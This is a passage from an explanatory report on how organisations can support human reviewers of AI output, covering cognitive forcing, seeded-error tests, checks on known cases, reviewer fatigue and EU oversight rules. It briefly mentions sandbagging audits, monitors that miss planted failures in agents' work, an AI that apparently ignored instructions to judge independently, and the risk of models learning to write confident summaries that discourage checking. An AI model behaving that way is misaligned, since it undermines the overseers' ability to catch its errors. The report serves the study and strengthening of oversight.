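Organisations can also change how reviewers work without changing the tool. For example, they can ask reviewers to record a verdict before seeing the AI's, which is a form of cognitive forcing. The medical trials suggest that this won't reliably stop people from giving in to bad advice, but it does preserve an independent opinion that someone can later compare with the AI's. Park and colleagues had no such record for the student auditors who submitted the AI's draft reports unchanged.

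The AI should not see the reviewer's verdict either. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't.

An independent verdict is most valuable when the reviewer knows something the AI doesn't. *Confirmation bias a challenge for scalable oversight* reports two experiments in which simple procedures for checking a model's answers gave people no overall advantage. It also reanalyses earlier studies in which such procedures seemed to help, and finds that people probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. People's knowledge advantage shrinks as models improve.

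### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

*EduPanel* (2026) describes a test in which experts checked the output of an AI judge that rates teaching videos, with some errors planted in it. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 55% of errors that were 4 points off, but only 29% of those that were 2 points off. How good reviewers appear to be therefore depends heavily on the size of the planted errors.

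The experts changed their own ratings almost as often after seeing a correct output (17%) as after seeing a planted error (21%). Organisations therefore need to check both whether reviewers object to an error and whether the error affects their final verdict.

AI companies have begun to test their automated monitors in this way. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the safety organisation Apollo Research has planted failures in records of AI agents' work to see what monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI miss. Nobody has published a similar test of the people who review what those monitors flag. The paper argues that companies should measure how many failures the whole process catches. If monitors cover 90% of the agents' activity and flag 80% of the failures in it, and reviewers recognise 60% of the flagged failures, the process catches only 43% of all failures, although testing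 the monitors alone would give a figure of 80%.

Seeded errors could also improve reviewers' judgement, since people tend to look harder when faults are more common, but none of these studies tested whether they do. An employer who uses seeded errors to assess individuals needs a fair number of them, because a reviewer who normally catches 80% will miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time.

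### Checking the tool on known cases

Reviewers can test a tool on cases they already know the answers to before relying on it. The sandbagging auditors did this with their probes and correctly ignored the one that failed. But a good test result can create false confidence, as the 96% validation score may have done in the heart-sound trial.

Repeating the check would help reviewers notice when an AI has become less accurate. Suppose a hospital regularly tests its heart-sound AI on ten recordings with known diagnoses and investigates if the AI gets seven or fewer right. If the AI were still 96% accurate, each test would have less than a 1% chance of triggering an investigation. If its accuracy had fallen to 60%, the chance would be about 83%. By comparison, only an eighth of the people in the trial mentioned the decline unprompted.

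This is a calculation, not a tested remedy, and it assumes that new cases resemble the known ones. For example, old recordings wouldn't reveal a fault in the hospital's new microphones. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers also watch for shifts in how common each diagnosis is and in results for different groups of patients. A physician who sees one patient at a time would have difficulty spotting these shifts.

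### Keeping reviewers skilled and alert

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who oversee AI gradually lose the skills that oversight requires unless developers and employers provide support. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator still has to take over when something unusual happens. People who oversee AI agents also face a stream of approval requests and may stop reading them closely.

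Mitchell and colleagues warn that training could make this worse. If a company treats approvals as a sign of success, and tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, the company may train its models to produce confident summaries that discourage checking.

The argument is plausible, but much of the evidence is indirect. It includes developers' accounts of their own boredom, research on other kinds of automation, and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. None of these measures whether auditors become worse at auditing. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that following an agent through a long plan is much harder than judging a search result, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Adapting may be difficult for these reasons, but they don't show that people will fail to do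 it.

Better explanations and records are unlikely to solve the problem on their own, because a tired reviewer may not read an explanation carefully, and no display can make up for a shift that is too long. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend combining changes to tools with changes to working conditions. They list more than 20 remedies but test none. The table shows some of these remedies and how they performed in the studies described here.

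| Remedy | How it would work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Record one's own view first | The reviewer commits to an answer before seeing the AI's | Tested, with mixed results |
| Seeded errors | Missed errors lead to a break, a change of task or retraining | Tested as a measure of reviewers, but not as a way to improve them |
| Monitoring of review times | Faster reviews with the same approval rate may indicate fatigue | Only proposed |
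| Breaks and rotation | Reviewers stop or change tasks before their attention fades | Only proposed |
| Practice without AI | Reviewers regularly do the underlying task themselves | Only proposed |
| Separate roles | Nobody reviews work that they would benefit from approving | Only proposed |

Some of these changes have drawbacks. Monitoring review times is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and reviewers who know they are being timed could leave a page open for longer.

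Good judgement also has little effect if the reviewer can't act on it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that overseers need the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce risk. A commentary on medical AI, summarised in the Duke Health AI Evaluation & Governance Program's *Comment*, adds that they need time. Both lists are proposals, but they help identify what a remedy leaves out. Cognitive forcing, for example, doesn't help a reviewer whose manager ignores objections.

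Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires some support for people who oversee high-risk systems in use, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, but not for auditors in general. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, interpret outputs correctly with the tools available, and override or stop the system. These rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the EU revised the timetable that year, so organisations should check the official text for their date. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) explains why compliance is hard to test. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button or that overseers received a warning about automation bias, but it can't show that they would catch a wrong output. Participants in the heart-sound trial knew the AI's validation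 score, had images to help them interpret the sounds and were free to overrule the AI, yet most didn't notice that it was failing. An experiment can reveal such problems, but it requires money and expertise, and its results may not apply to another workplace or to the next version of the system. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with an experiment when the checklist doesn't give a clear answer.
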